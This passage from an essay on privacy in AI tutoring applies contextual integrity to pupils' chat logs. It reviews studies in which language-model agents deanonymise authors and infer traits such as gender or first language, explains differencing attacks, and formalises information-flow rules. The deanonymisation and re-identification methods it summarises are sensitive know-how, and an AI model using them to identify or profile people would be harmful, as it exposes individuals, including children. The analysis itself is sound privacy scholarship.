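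Ito and colleagues also asked 19 university students about sharing such logs with outside researchers. Five said they would behave differently if the logs carried their names. One expected to take fewer notes so as not to "show off my lack of knowledge to others". After the researchers explained pseudonyms, nobody said they would behave differently. None of the 19 had known that someone could still single them out in pseudonymous logs, and five became less willing to share when they learned this. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that pseudonyms keep students candid partly because students overestimate the protection they give.

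### Recognising people by what they write

Identifying someone from her writing used to take a skilled investigator hours, but Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated the work in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and account handles. An AI agent with web search then named 226 of the users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and declined to answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, so the success rate would be lower for most anonymous accounts.

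Interviews are closer to tutoring dialogue. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had a language model write 822 interviews using facts about real people who had public web pages. The best models, again with web search, named the person in 47–48% of them. Wen and Li then took a sample of the transcripts that models had identified and masked every named entity, such as a place or an organisation. At least one model still identified 85.3% of the sample. Replacing the identifying details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the models' average accuracy, though several models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

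The 85.3% applies only to transcripts that were already vulnerable. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews about people's use of AI at work, they verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. The true share may be higher, because nobody outside the company that ran the interviews has a list of names to check against. Even so, most people who give an anonymous interview are much harder to find than people with public web pages.

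Some models can now identify a text's author without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although the reviews had never been public. It also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. The model mostly identifies people whose other writing was probably in its training data. It identified the account behind 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by users with none.

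Lena is therefore fairly safe from this method. Most 12-year-olds have published little, and longer texts are easier to attribute than the few words pupils usually type to a tutor. A graduate student who blogs often is more exposed. None of the studies reviewed here tried to identify pupils from tutoring dialogue, and Desai and colleagues did not include coursework when they tested author identification.

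A recipient that already holds other writing by the same child poses a greater danger. Suppose a company has Lena's school essays under her name and her tutoring messages without it. Lermen and colleagues tested something similar with adults. They split each Reddit user's comments into two profiles with a year's gap between them. Their system matched about a third of 5,000 users to the right profile among 10,000 candidates, and 99% of the matches it proposed were correct. Each profile could draw on hundreds of comments, far more than most pupils would type in a few lessons. Still, a developer who deletes the code connecting a pupil's sessions can't be sure nobody will reconnect them.

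In another experiment, the researchers compared what people wrote about films in different Reddit forums, and the amount of shared material made a large difference. With the system set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it found 3.1% of users who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Masking still does some good. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a trial of 100 queries in which a Claude model, instructed to recover the hidden details, recovered only 1.53% of the values replaced by placeholders and none of those replaced by realistic substitutes. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue that developers often overestimate this kind of protection, because readers can draw inferences from the remaining text. These positions are compatible, since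 a reader who can't tell which school "[school]" replaced may still recognise the student from everything else she says.

Changing the wording helps too. When Desai and colleagues had a model rewrite texts to disguise the author's style, two models' success at identifying who wrote one set of private peer reviews fell from about 41% to about 15%. It fell much less for stories and research papers. Version B, which replaces Lena's words with a program's, should therefore protect her identity better than Version A, which keeps them.

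### Guessing facts about a student

A recipient may still learn about a student without knowing who she is. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, could infer students' gender and first-language background from their essays. When it gave a definite answer, it was right 86–96% of the time about gender and 75–87% about first language. These figures exclude essays for which it answered "uncertain", so they overstate what it could learn from an average essay.

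Such guesses may affect how software treats the student. GPT-4o also marked the essays, and in some sets its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them. The identification may not have caused the larger errors, because an essay with many signs of a second language could be both easier to identify and harder to mark. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024) avoids this problem by telling models a student's characteristics outright. On average, the models showed the most bias by income. Bias by disability and religion was also very high when measured by the largest difference between groups.

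The closest evidence on health comes from conversations about mental health. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model extracted an average of nine personal attributes from each of 240 invented conversations. Its first guess was right for 80.4% of demographic and socioeconomic attributes, such as age and marital status, and 74.6% of mental health attributes. Much of this required no deduction, since speakers often stated their age or sex. The invented speakers were also unusually frank, with a past or present mental health condition coming up in 97.5% of their conversations, compared with 57.5% in the comparison dataset. A recipient would learn far less about a student from a lesson on fractions.

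None of the studies reviewed here tests what a recipient can infer from dialogue between tutoring agents, or measures how well a model can detect disability, mood or family circumstances from tutoring data. The best evidence is for inferring home language, and it comes from essays. Students might still reveal the other details in dialogue. For example, a pupil who types "I left my book at my dad's" has probably told the tutor that her parents live apart, and a filter that looks for names would not remove the sentence.

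### How small clues add up

A single chat message usually reveals little, but a tutor may see the same student for months. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of students have a certain learning condition. One pattern of mistakes appears in 60% of the students who have it and in 10% of those who don't. For a student who shows the pattern, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the condition as

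(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.03 / 0.125 = 0.24

Now suppose she also shows a second pattern, which is equally informative and independent of the first. The 24% becomes the new starting point:

(0.24 × 0.6) / (0.24 × 0.6 + 0.76 × 0.1) ≈ 0.65

The same calculation is easier to follow with a group of 1,000 students.

| Patterns the recipient has seen | Students with the condition | Students without it | Probability of the condition |
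|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Two | 18 | 9.5 | 65% |
| Three | 10.8 | 0.95 | 92% |

The recipient can get from 24% to 65% only if it knows that both patterns come from the same student. If the messages arrive unlinked, it sees what might be two students, each with a 24% chance of having the condition. A code such as "student 17" is enough to link the messages, so removing names does not prevent this kind of inference if such a code remains.

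Two patterns are independent if, among students with the condition, those who show one are no more likely than the rest to show the other, and the same holds among students without it. The repeated errors behind Lena's "third time this month" are not independent. A student who has misunderstood how to add fractions will keep making the same mistake whether or not she has a learning condition, so the repetition adds little evidence of one. Two different mistakes can also share a cause unrelated to any condition, such as two weeks off school. An agent that treated every repeated error as new evidence would soon be nearly certain that children who had only missed a lesson had a learning condition.

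The recipient also has to take into account the patterns it looks for and doesn't find. If a student shows the first pattern but not the second, the probability falls from 24% to about 12%.

Even a careful calculation leaves many mistakes. Of the 27.5 students in the table who show both patterns, 9.5 don't have the condition, and 32 of the 50 students who have it don't show both. A 65% chance that a student has the condition might be a good reason for a teacher to arrange a proper assessment. But if a placement agent moved every student who shows both patterns to a slower class, about one in three would be there because of a condition they didn't have.

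### Does permission to see mistakes cover a diagnosis?

Nissenbaum describes this kind of reasoning with the metaphor of a "data food chain". Data higher up the chain, such as a suspected diagnosis, come from data lower down, such as a list of wrong answers. One of her examples is the American retailer Target, which analysed purchases to work out which customers were pregnant.

Nissenbaum argues that if a norm lets a recipient have some type of information only on certain terms, the recipient can't get around the norm by inferring the information. Her example is a norm under which Facebook may learn a user's sexual orientation only if the user posts it. Facebook would still violate that norm if it deduced the user's orientation from their friends. A company in Target's position could offer the defence that it obtained the shopping records legitimately and may draw whatever conclusions it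 likes from them, but Nissenbaum rejects this.

By the same argument, permission to see Lena's wrong answers doesn't cover holding a suspected diagnosis, which is a different type of information with its own appropriate recipients, perhaps her parents, her teacher and an educational psychologist. Neither the hint agent nor the company that develops products is one of them.

An inference is a violation only if the norms for the *inferred* fact don't allow the recipient to have it. A good teacher who sees the same mistakes is supposed to consider whether the student has a learning difficulty and raise the possibility with the right people. The norms of education allow teachers to hold such suspicions.

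Nissenbaum wants each flow evaluated separately. This sometimes supports tighter control of the original data, but she doesn't claim that the stricter norms always apply to it. If they did, a tutor might have to treat every wrong answer as a medical record. She compares the original data to ammonium nitrate, an ordinary fertiliser that terrorists have used in bombs. In 2011 the American government proposed registering anyone who bought or sold more than a set amount, without banning sales.

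Limiting the amount of data shared would also suit tutoring records. The hint agent could receive just the current mistake, while only the agent that plans Lena's lessons received a linked history. Each independent pattern in that history raises the probability of a diagnosis, so shortening it would do more to prevent a recipient from inferring one than removing her name.

Conclusions about a person can use invented categories as well as medical ones. Nissenbaum mentions "rural everlasting", a marketing label that data brokers invented for older, less educated people with little money who live in the countryside. She sees no reason to treat such labels more leniently than a natural category like heart disease, because both single people out for different treatment. A tutoring company that sorted pupils into "fast finishers" and "low persisters" would need to justify who received those labels,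 even though no doctor or teacher had used them.

Software can also treat people differently without using any label, for example by grouping pupils who respond alike and giving each group different exercises. Nissenbaum raises this possibility but sets it aside as speculative. Contextual integrity has difficulty with such cases because its norms must specify a type of information, and there may not be one here.

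### Clicks, keystrokes and response times

Nissenbaum meets a similar difficulty at the bottom of the chain with what she calls "data primitives", such as the electrical pulse from a mouse click, a motion sensor's signal or a pair of GPS coordinates. She compares them to a mark in wet sand, which a passer-by may recognise as a footprint and a skilled tracker may recognise as the footprint of someone limping. Privacy norms concern things that people understand, such as grades and illnesses, not electrical pulses. She admits that data without meaning therefore escape CI's norms entirely.

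In her view, rival theories only postpone the problem. Defining privacy as control over personal information can cover every pulse, but people can't make a real choice about data whose significance they don't understand.

Whether a tutor's response times count as data primitives depends on how much they have been interpreted. A log entry for a key press at 16:02:11.304 is a primitive, but "Lena spent four minutes on an exercise that usually takes her one" is not, because any teacher would know what it meant. Pupils surveyed by Li and colleagues were more willing to let a tutor use how long they stayed stuck than whether they were paying attention. A program might estimate both from the same timing log, so pupils who agree to share the log have not necessarily agreed to both uses.

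The rhythm of a pupil's typing might reveal something about her attention, tiredness or motor control, although none of the studies reviewed here tests this with an AI tutor. Nissenbaum's nearest example is a project that used smartphone data, including how quickly people reacted to texts, to predict impulsivity. A PII filter would pass a log of Lena's keystrokes because it contains no names. Someone applying contextual integrity would also struggle to object when the tutor sent it, since neither Lena nor her parents have any expectation about the gaps between her key presses.

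An analyst who waits until a recipient draws a meaningful conclusion before applying the norm for that conclusion is judging flows case by case. Nissenbaum once thought this would protect privacy well enough, but by 2019 she thought the scale of data collection had overwhelmed this approach, and she called passively waiting for clear breaches "untenable". She wants companies to let others inspect how they get from raw data to meaningful facts, and to bear the burden of showing that the results do no harm. She points out that some companies already know quite well what their raw data can reveal, because finding out is their business.

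This would require a tutoring company to consider what a recipient could infer from a timing log before passing it on. But developers can't always predict that, and Nissenbaum gives no firm answer on what they owe people when they can't. Often the company can avoid the problem by sending the interpreted fact instead of the log. "Stuck for four minutes" is enough for the hint agent to decide whether to step in, and Lena, her parents and her teacher can all have an opinion about it.

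## If nobody can identify the student, does contextual integrity still apply?

Contextual integrity (CI) applies to flows of personal information, and each of its norms has a subject, the person the information is about. Suppose a tutoring company removes identifiers so thoroughly that no recipient could ever tell that Lena wrote "I didn't take my pills today." The message then seems to have no subject. If so, no privacy norm covers it, and the company can sell it to a toy manufacturer without violating anyone's privacy.

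The evidence that students often remain recognisable after stripping shows only that many stripped messages still have a subject, so it doesn't answer this objection. A defender of CI also can't easily say that the theory works with one of its five parameters missing. Nissenbaum concedes that the raw signal from a mouse click escapes privacy norms because it has no meaning, and so no recognisable type of information. If a missing information type can put a flow beyond CI, a missing subject should too. Someone who makes this objection can still think the sale is exploitative or unfair to children, but they would need a theory other than CI to explain why.

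### What makes information personal?

European law defines personal data as information about someone who can be identified. If CI used that definition, the objection would succeed immediately. Schwartz and Solove (2011) write in *The PII Problem* that privacy laws in general rest on a similar assumption, that there can be no privacy harm without PII. They add that the laws have no uniform definition of PII.

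Nissenbaum's own wording is broader. She writes of "information about persons" in her 2019 article, and Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) treat personal information as "information about people" in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*. Neither phrase requires the person to be identifiable. "A pupil missed her pills" is about a person even if no reader can work out which one.

The subject of a norm is also usually a role. For example, the norm that a doctor may discuss a patient's symptoms with colleagues applies to patients in general. An analyst can therefore complete the norm for a message stripped of identifiers by entering "a pupil" as the subject, although software that checks norms may need a particular person.

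A defender of the objection could accept all this and reply that even if norms are general, a violation always wrongs somebody. If nobody can trace the message to Lena, and it will never affect what happens to her, it is hard to say how the sale wrongs her. The disagreement is therefore about whether a person has to be traceable to be wronged, and the answer may depend on how much still connects the message to her.

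### A learner ID instead of a name

Suppose first that the company replaces Lena's name with a permanent code and passes on "student 17: adds numerators and denominators; third time this month."

Companies often call such a code an "anonymous identifier". Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that this means only that the code isn't a name or another common identifier. The company can still distinguish the person from everyone else and recognise her when she comes back. They compare such codes to the American social security number, which the government issued to run its welfare programmes. Other institutions adopted the number because it was unique and people already knew it, and it is now sensitive because it connects so many records. A learner ID could become sensitive in the same way if a school district used the same one for its mathematics tutor, reading app and attendance register.

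Barocas and Nissenbaum's main argument is that anonymity is valuable because it keeps you out of reach, so that nobody can knock on your door, phone you or hold you accountable. People whom a company can't identify may still be "reachable" in this sense. They quote Joseph Turow, who studies media and marketing, on a company that knows 100 facts about him and treats him accordingly: "what's the difference if they know my name or not?" In a shorter article from the same year, *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, they accept that anonymous identifiers make it harder for someone to turn up at your home with a folder of embarrassing facts, but argue that the identifiers don't limit how the organisation itself treats you, including which opportunities it offers.

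For example, a tutor may adapt to a learner identified only as student 17. After she makes the same mistake three times, the tutor classifies her as weak at fractions and gives her easier exercises for a month, and she falls behind her class. The record clearly has a subject even without her name, because its use affects a particular student.

Reaching a pupil isn't wrong in itself, since a tutor has to respond to each pupil differently to teach. A tutor that uses student 17's record to choose a better hint is doing what she came for, but using the same record to show her advertisements for a paid catch-up course breaks the norm of educational purpose. The company has obligations to the pupils it can reach, but only the norms of education can establish what those obligations are.

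The argument also applies only if whoever holds the records can reach the pupil. The product-development company could receive two years of student 17's mistakes and have no way to show her an exercise or an advertisement, even though it might know more about her work on fractions than her teacher does. Barocas and Nissenbaum also worry that unidentified people are "comprehensibly represented" in records, but they don't explain why this matters if nobody acts on the records. Reachability can also be too broad a test. A tutor with no memory reaches Lena every time it answers her, and hardly anyone would call that a privacy problem.

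CI's conclusions are therefore secure when the recipient can affect the pupil, as her tutor can, but less secure when the recipient is a company that only has a file. Even then, the file describes one particular child, and a later contract with her school could give the company a way to affect her.

### Messages that are linkable by content

Suppose the company removes the code too, and two messages arrive a week apart. One reads, "My twin's in the top group and I can't even add fractions." The other reads, "My twin finished ages ago, I got 4/6 again." Anyone who compares them might guess that the same pupil wrote both.

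Once the two remarks are linked, the recipient has a short history of one pupil, including how she sees herself compared with her twin. CI treats this history as a new type of information with its own norms, as it does a suspected diagnosis. An analyst can therefore object to linking the messages while accepting that each could be sent on its own.

The legal scholar Jane Yakowitz generally opposes privacy limits on data, but she wants penalties for researchers who re-identify people in anonymised datasets. Nissenbaum takes this as support for her view that being able to extract information doesn't justify extracting it. The same reasoning would support a ban on linking messages. A designer could make the ban part of the transmission principle, so that the recipient gets the messages on condition that it doesn't try to work out which ones belong together.

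Contextual integrity therefore supports a fairly strong objection to a company that links the messages, but a weaker one to a company that only has the ability to link them. Almost any large collection of chat messages is partly linkable, so a norm against holding linkable messages would forbid most sharing.

A recipient can also link messages wrongly. If two different pupils with twins wrote the two messages, the combined profile describes no real child, but a tutor that uses it to choose exercises will still give some child the wrong ones. That child has a complaint even though the profile doesn't accurately describe her, because reachability depends on whom the company treats differently.

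### One message on its own

Suppose next that "I didn't take my pills today" is one line in a shuffled file, with no code, no date and nothing else from the same pupil. The toy manufacturer that buys the file can't find Lena, show her anything or connect the remark with other facts about her, so the argument from reachability doesn't apply.

A better defence of CI is that the flow had a subject when the tutoring company sold the message, because the company knew whose it was or could have looked it up. This holds even if the manufacturer couldn't identify anyone when it opened the file. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice similarly made an organisation's duty to inform people depend on whether the organisation itself could identify them. The duty of confidentiality also falls on whoever received the confidence, and Lena confided in the tutor.

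This gives the information flow a subject but doesn't establish a violation. A teacher who tells the class that somebody added the denominators also knows which pupil it was, and does nothing wrong. A violation requires a norm that forbids the flow, and people can reasonably disagree about whether confidentiality covers a sentence that nobody will ever trace to its author. The defence also fails completely if the tutor has no accounts and never knew who was typing.

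We could also judge the practice instead of the single message. Selling one untraceable sentence may not affect Lena, but pupils who knew about such sales might confide less, which would harm teaching. The interviews by Ito and colleagues give this argument little support, since students who understood that their logs carried pseudonyms did not expect to behave differently.

CI might also gain the concept of "origin", which Nissenbaum was working on in 2019 with Sebastian Benthall, Anupam Datta and Michael Tschantz for cases where the type of information no longer gave enough protection. They had unexpected inferences in mind, but the idea could also help when the subject is missing, because a sentence still came from a lesson after every identifier has been removed. A norm could then restrict what children type in lessons to those who teach them, whether or not anyone can tell which child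 typed it. Without some such addition, CI gives a possible but insecure objection to the sale.

### Statistics from thousands of pupils

Finally, suppose the company reports that 31% of its 8,000 pupils add numerators and denominators. This figure isn't about any one pupil, and CI gives no reason to object to it. That seems right, since the figure helps a teacher see how common this fraction mistake is without revealing anything about Lena.

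Contextual integrity still applies to what happens before and after the company calculates the figure. Each pupil's record first has to reach whoever does the counting. Later, somebody may use a pattern in the results to draw a conclusion about a particular child.

Barocas and Nissenbaum describe how the retailer Target did this with pregnancy. It identified what was distinctive about the earlier purchases of customers who had joined its baby shower registry, then looked for the same patterns among women who had not disclosed a pregnancy. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because what a few people disclose can reveal the same fact about many others. They cite a study by Alan Mislove and colleagues, who could infer several attributes of users across a social network when as few as 20% revealed theirs.

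A tutoring company could do something similar. Suppose 400 of its 8,000 families say their child has dyscalculia, a learning disability that affects arithmetic. The company finds a pattern of mistakes that these children share and looks for it among the other 7,600. Lena's family has told the company nothing about her health, but the company now suspects she has dyscalculia too. An analyst using CI can object to this inference, because the norms for a diagnosis may not allow the company to hold one. CI gives the analyst no grounds to object to the 400 families' disclosures or the general rule the company learned from them, even though the suspicion depends on both.

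Pooling doesn't always hide individuals, either. Suppose one report shows that 412 of 8,000 pupils have mentioned medication, and the next shows 411 of 7,999. Anyone who knows that Lena's departure was the only change can infer that she had mentioned it. This is a differencing attack, and it gives the information a subject again. Only statistics that hide each pupil's contribution are sure to raise no objection under CI.

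### "The Danger of Contextual Integrity"

It is less clear how CI applies when a message is harder to connect to a pupil. Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that uncertainty in the theory would help companies. He imagines a neutral judge who sincerely tries to apply CI in lawsuits between companies and the people whose data they use.

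The judge would have to weigh autonomy, efficiency, security, democracy and other values, which CI does not rank. The judge would also have to decide what the context is, and the two sides would disagree. Google, for example, could reject Nissenbaum's comparison of web search to a library and say its users are customers. Diamantis adds that Google could instead accept the comparison and argue that it may demand identification before a search. He had to hand over his driver's licence when he took his son to get a library card. A tutoring company could likewise agree that it resembles a school and claim a school's right to know each pupil's name and age.

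Companies can pay for better lawyers and experts, so Diamantis expects them to win more of these arguments. He also expects judges' mistakes to favour them over time. If a judge wrongly forbids a data practice, the company can change it slightly and try again, but if a judge wrongly allows one, it can become the norm that later judges start from. Earlier decisions would give later judges little guidance, because a ruling about one social context would be hard to apply to another.

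Diamantis suggests three changes to CI that might help. CI could define the context from one party's point of view, such as that of the person the data describe. It could rank the values a judge has to weigh. It could prohibit some practices outright, even if people have become used to them. He isn't sure the result would still be contextual integrity. He doesn't claim another theory would do better, and he allows that CI may be the best available.

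His argument about uncertainty is weaker for stripped messages than for most data. Many privacy laws have a clear rule that information without PII gets no protection, so a company selling untraceable messages would win automatically. A vague standard would at least give Lena's parents a case to make.

The prediction about mistakes is harder to answer. Diamantis describes CI's older procedure, which starts from established norms. Under Nissenbaum's 2019 version, a court could in principle judge a practice directly and reject it even if it had become normal. But someone would have to sue, and parents are unlikely to do so over a message with no name on it that they don't know the company sold.

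Critics of CI have received few direct replies. By Diamantis's count, only six papers by Nissenbaum and her frequent co-authors cite the earlier critics he discusses. He quotes her 2010 book, where she admits that the framework seems to have no protection against gradual shifts in practice and hopes that the strength of social contexts will stop such shifts.

Two other works are relevant to his argument, though neither replies to it. Elizabeth O'Neill, in a reply to van de Poel, describes how the approach can balance caution with the need for change. Mussgnug (2024), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, criticises the idea that AI is new ethical ground and defends keeping the established norms of the settings where people use it. If Mussgnug is right, a tutoring company can't escape the norms of education by calling its product new. That would limit arguments about which context applies,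 but the norms of education could still change gradually in the company's favour.

### Do other theories do better?

Suppose the tutoring company sells each kind of data to a developer of educational products without telling the pupils' families. The main theories differ on whether the sale is wrong.

| Theory | Messages under a learner ID | Messages linkable by content | One untraceable message | Pooled statistics |
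|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual integrity | Probably wrong | Wrong if the developer links them | Possibly wrong | Not wrong in themselves |
| Control over information | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong if the words still count as information about Lena | Wrong only for using her data without asking |
| Breach of confidence | Wrong if the developer could recognise her | Wrong if the developer could recognise her | Possibly wrong, but probably lawful in England | Not wrong |
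| Harm | Wrong if it leaves her worse off | Wrong if it leaves her worse off | Not wrong | Wrong if it leaves pupils worse off |
| Group and relational accounts | Wrong if it affects similar pupils badly | Wrong if it affects similar pupils badly | Not wrong | Wrong if it affects similar pupils badly |
| Differential privacy | Fails the test | Fails the test | Fails the test | Passes with enough noise |

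Some of the agreement exists because the theories overlap. *Unity in Privacy Diversity* compares six well-known accounts of privacy, including Nissenbaum's contextual integrity and Alan Westin's theory of privacy as control. It finds that all six overlap considerably with the idea that privacy gives people spaces where they can be themselves.

**Control and consent.** If privacy is control over information about oneself, Lena's family can complain that nobody asked them, wherever the message went. But on this view, sending it to any recipient would require permission, even the hint agent that Lena is waiting to hear from.

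Barocas and Nissenbaum doubt that such permission can be well informed. An electricity company can explain that it uses smart meters to monitor consumption and advise customers, but it can't explain everything it might later discover, such as what time a household goes to bed. Consent also doesn't protect Lena from the 400 families' disclosures, because the tutoring company can form its suspicion whether or not her own family agrees to share a diagnosis.

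Barocas and Nissenbaum prefer the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill's account of consent as a limited waiver of norms that already apply. A patient who joins a drug trial hasn't agreed to take other drugs. Similarly, parents who let the tutor share Lena's mistakes haven't waived its duty to keep quiet about her pills. On this view, consent depends on norms like those in CI, so the two theories complement each other.

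Breach of confidence is a natural explanation of what could be wrong with selling the untraceable message. A duty of confidence comes from the relationship in which someone shared the information, so it might hold even if the buyer never learns who Lena is.

English law has not recognised a duty of confidence that continues once names are removed. In the *Source Informatics* case of 1999, a data company wanted to pay pharmacists for details of prescriptions without the patients' names. The Court of Appeal held that supplying them would not breach the patients' confidence, because their identities would remain protected. A moral duty can be stricter than a legal one, but the decision makes it harder to claim that everybody recognises such a duty. However, the case concerned prescriptions rather than what children say in lessons.

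Under a theory based on harm, a sale is objectionable if it leaves somebody worse off. This explains what is wrong with a month of needlessly easy exercises, but it gives no reason to object if nobody can ever use a message against its author.

Barocas and Nissenbaum resist replacing privacy with harm because the cause of a harm affects the remedy. If a placement agent misjudges Lena because it received her remark about the pills, the company should stop sending such remarks. Restricting what the agent receives won't help if it misjudges her because its test questions are badly written.

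**Group privacy and relational accounts.** Accounts of group privacy hold that groups can have privacy interests of their own. Relational accounts concern how information about some people lets a company act on others. Both can explain how the 400 families' disclosures affect Lena even if nobody mishandled her records. They can also explain what is wrong with the company giving all pupils at rural schools a worse free course because pooled statistics show that those pupils rarely buy extra lessons.

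But it isn't always clear who could make the complaint. Pupils who share a pattern of mistakes may not know they form a group, so they can't consent together or choose someone to speak for them.

**Differential privacy.** This is a mathematical standard for publishing results from a dataset. A randomised procedure M meets it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

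P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The number ε limits how much difference one person's data can make, and a smaller ε gives more protection. With ε = 0.5, the company could publish the number of pupils who mentioned medication after adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8. This noise hardly affects a count of 412, but it defeats the differencing attack. If someone thought there was a 5% chance that Lena was one of the 412, the noisy count could raise this to about 8% at most.

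Differential privacy doesn't require anyone to decide who the subject is or what the norms of education are, so it doesn't distinguish good recipients from bad ones. An exact copy of Lena's message fails the test even when it goes to the hint agent, because the message would not exist if she hadn't typed it. The standard also doesn't prevent harmful inferences about people outside the data. The company could add noise while learning the pattern from the 400 families and still use that pattern to conclude that Lena probably has dyscalculia.

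CI best explains the case of messages under a learner ID, because it can allow the flow to the hint agent and condemn the sale without relying on separate permission for each. When messages can be linked by their content, CI, control and harm all give Lena reasons to object if somebody assembles a profile of her. If selling a single untraceable message is wrong, breach of confidence explains why more directly than CI does. CI can include confidentiality in a transmission principle, but it doesn't show that the duty of confidentiality still applies once nobody can trace the message to her.

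Theories other than CI are mostly better suited to pooled statistics. Differential privacy deals best with the risk that a published count exposes a pupil whose data went into it. Group, relational and harm-based accounts deal better with how the results affect pupils who contributed no data. CI becomes relevant again when the company applies the results to one of those pupils. It can then be used to judge whether a company that teaches Lena fractions should hold a suspicion about her health.

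## Can the norms be written as rules for tutoring agents?

A person applying contextual integrity can take a week to decide whether a company should hold a suspicion about Lena's health, but a tutoring system forwards her message in about a second, usually without anyone looking at it. The norms of education can affect what the agents exchange only if somebody has already turned them into rules that software can apply. Contextual norms need not exist as explicit rules, as Engelmann and Nissenbaum point out, so whoever writes the software's rules may first have to work out what the norms are.

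### A logic for information flows

Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, expressed part of CI in temporal logic in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006). Temporal logic can describe what has to happen before or after an event. Radics (2009) summarises the model in a set of lecture slides, *Privacy in Context*. In the model, participants hold roles, such as doctor or student, and each role belongs to a single context. The content of a message is a set of pairs of a person and a type of information, such as (Lena, mistake in fractions). When a participant receives a message, the model adds those pairs to the record of what that participant knows.

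DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, built on this work to write out the parts of two American laws that govern the sharing of information. One was HIPAA, the health privacy law, and the other was the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which covers personal finance. Slightly simplified, their general formula is

G ∀p₁, p₂, m, q, t: (send(p₁, p₂, m) ∧ contains(m, q, t)) → (φ₁⁺ ∨ … ∨ φₙ⁺) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ … ∧ φₖ⁻)

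| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | At every moment |
| ∀ | For all |
| p₁, p₂ | The sender and the recipient |
| m | The message |
| q, t | A subject and a type of information |
| send(p₁, p₂, m) | p₁ sends m to p₂ |
| contains(m, q, t) | m contains information of type t about q |
| ∧, ∨, → | And; or; if … then |
| φ₁⁺ … φₙ⁺ | The norms that permit flows |
| φ₁⁻ … φₖ⁻ | The norms that forbid flows |

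Whenever anyone sends a message containing information about a person, at least one norm must permit the flow and none may forbid it. This must hold for every pair of subject and information type in the message.

A permitting norm is a list of conditions. HIPAA, for example, permits a hospital to disclose health information for treatment. A forbidding norm contains an "only if". Under HIPAA, the hospital may disclose psychotherapy notes only if the patient has authorised it, with a few exceptions. The formula has no symbol for the transmission principle, which appears inside the norms as conditions on other events. These events can be in the past, such as a patient's consent, or in the future, such as a notice that a bank has to send its customer within a year.

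HIPAA and GLBA start from opposite defaults. DeYoung and colleagues found 58 permitting norms, 7 forbidding norms and 19 exceptions in HIPAA, which forbids whatever it does not permit. GLBA has 5 forbidding norms and 10 exceptions, and it allows anything they do not rule out. A tutoring company also has to choose a default, and the choice matters a great deal if the company has written only a few rules.

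### Two rules for Lena's tutor

A permitting norm for the hint agent could look like this:

φ⁺ = inrole(p₁, intake(q)) ∧ inrole(p₂, hints(q)) ∧ (t ∈ maths-error) ∧ F delete(p₂, m)

The sender is the program that takes in pupil q's messages, the recipient is the agent that gives q hints, and the information is a type of mathematical error. F means "at some later time", so the hint agent must eventually delete the message. A real rule would add a deadline, such as the end of the lesson.

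A forbidding norm could protect remarks about health:

φ⁻ = (t ∈ health) → (inrole(p₂, nurse(q)) ∧ P asked(q, p₁, p₂, t))

P means "at some earlier time". Health information may go only to the pupil's school nurse, and only if the pupil has asked the sender to pass it on.

Suppose the tutor tries to send the hint agent Version A, which masks Lena's name and school, while the program that checks the rules still has a record that the message is hers. The mistake in fractions passes both norms, provided that the agent later deletes it. The remark about the pills fails both, because no norm permits it and the hint agent isn't a nurse. One failure is enough to block the whole message. Version B contains only the mistake, so the program allows it.

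If Lena asks the tutor to tell the nurse about her pills, φ⁻ no longer prohibits the message. The tutor still can't send it until somebody writes a norm that permits it, because under this formula a message isn't allowed just because no norm prohibits it.

The same kind of logic can express a duty to send information. HIPAA obliges hospitals to answer patients who ask for their records, typically within 30 days, and DeYoung and colleagues wrote this as a formula with a time limit. A similar rule could cover Sam, the pupil who was scared to go home. It would require the tutor to tell a responsible adult within ten minutes if a message contains a sign that a pupil is in danger.

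### How stripping can switch the rules off

Every norm in the formula comes after the arrow, so it applies only if contains(m, q, t) is true of some person q. If the system strips PII before it checks the rules, the checking program may find "[name]" in place of a pupil and classify the message as being about nobody. The part before the arrow is then false, and in logic an if-then statement with a false "if" counts as true, so the program would approve any flow of Version A, including a sale to a toy company. Stricter norms wouldn't help, because they would also come after the arrow. Sam's alert would fail for the same reason.

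HIPAA doesn't protect de-identified records, which is more or less what the lawmakers wanted. But the developer of a tutoring system could disable every privacy rule by accident, by running two programs in the wrong order.

The remedy is to classify the message before removing identifiers from it. Datta, Blocki and colleagues assume in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* that the sender tags each message with the types of information in it and the person they concern. Lena's tutor could do this before masking her name, then replace "Lena" in the tag with a placeholder that means "some pupil". The tag for Version A would still list health information about a pupil, so φ⁻ would still block the message. The tutor would also have to look up which hint agent is Lena's before discarding her name.

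A placeholder doesn't settle whether privacy norms should cover a message that nobody can trace, but it does require the developer to decide. If the rules are in the wrong order, the software exempts such messages by default.

### Collecting rules from the public

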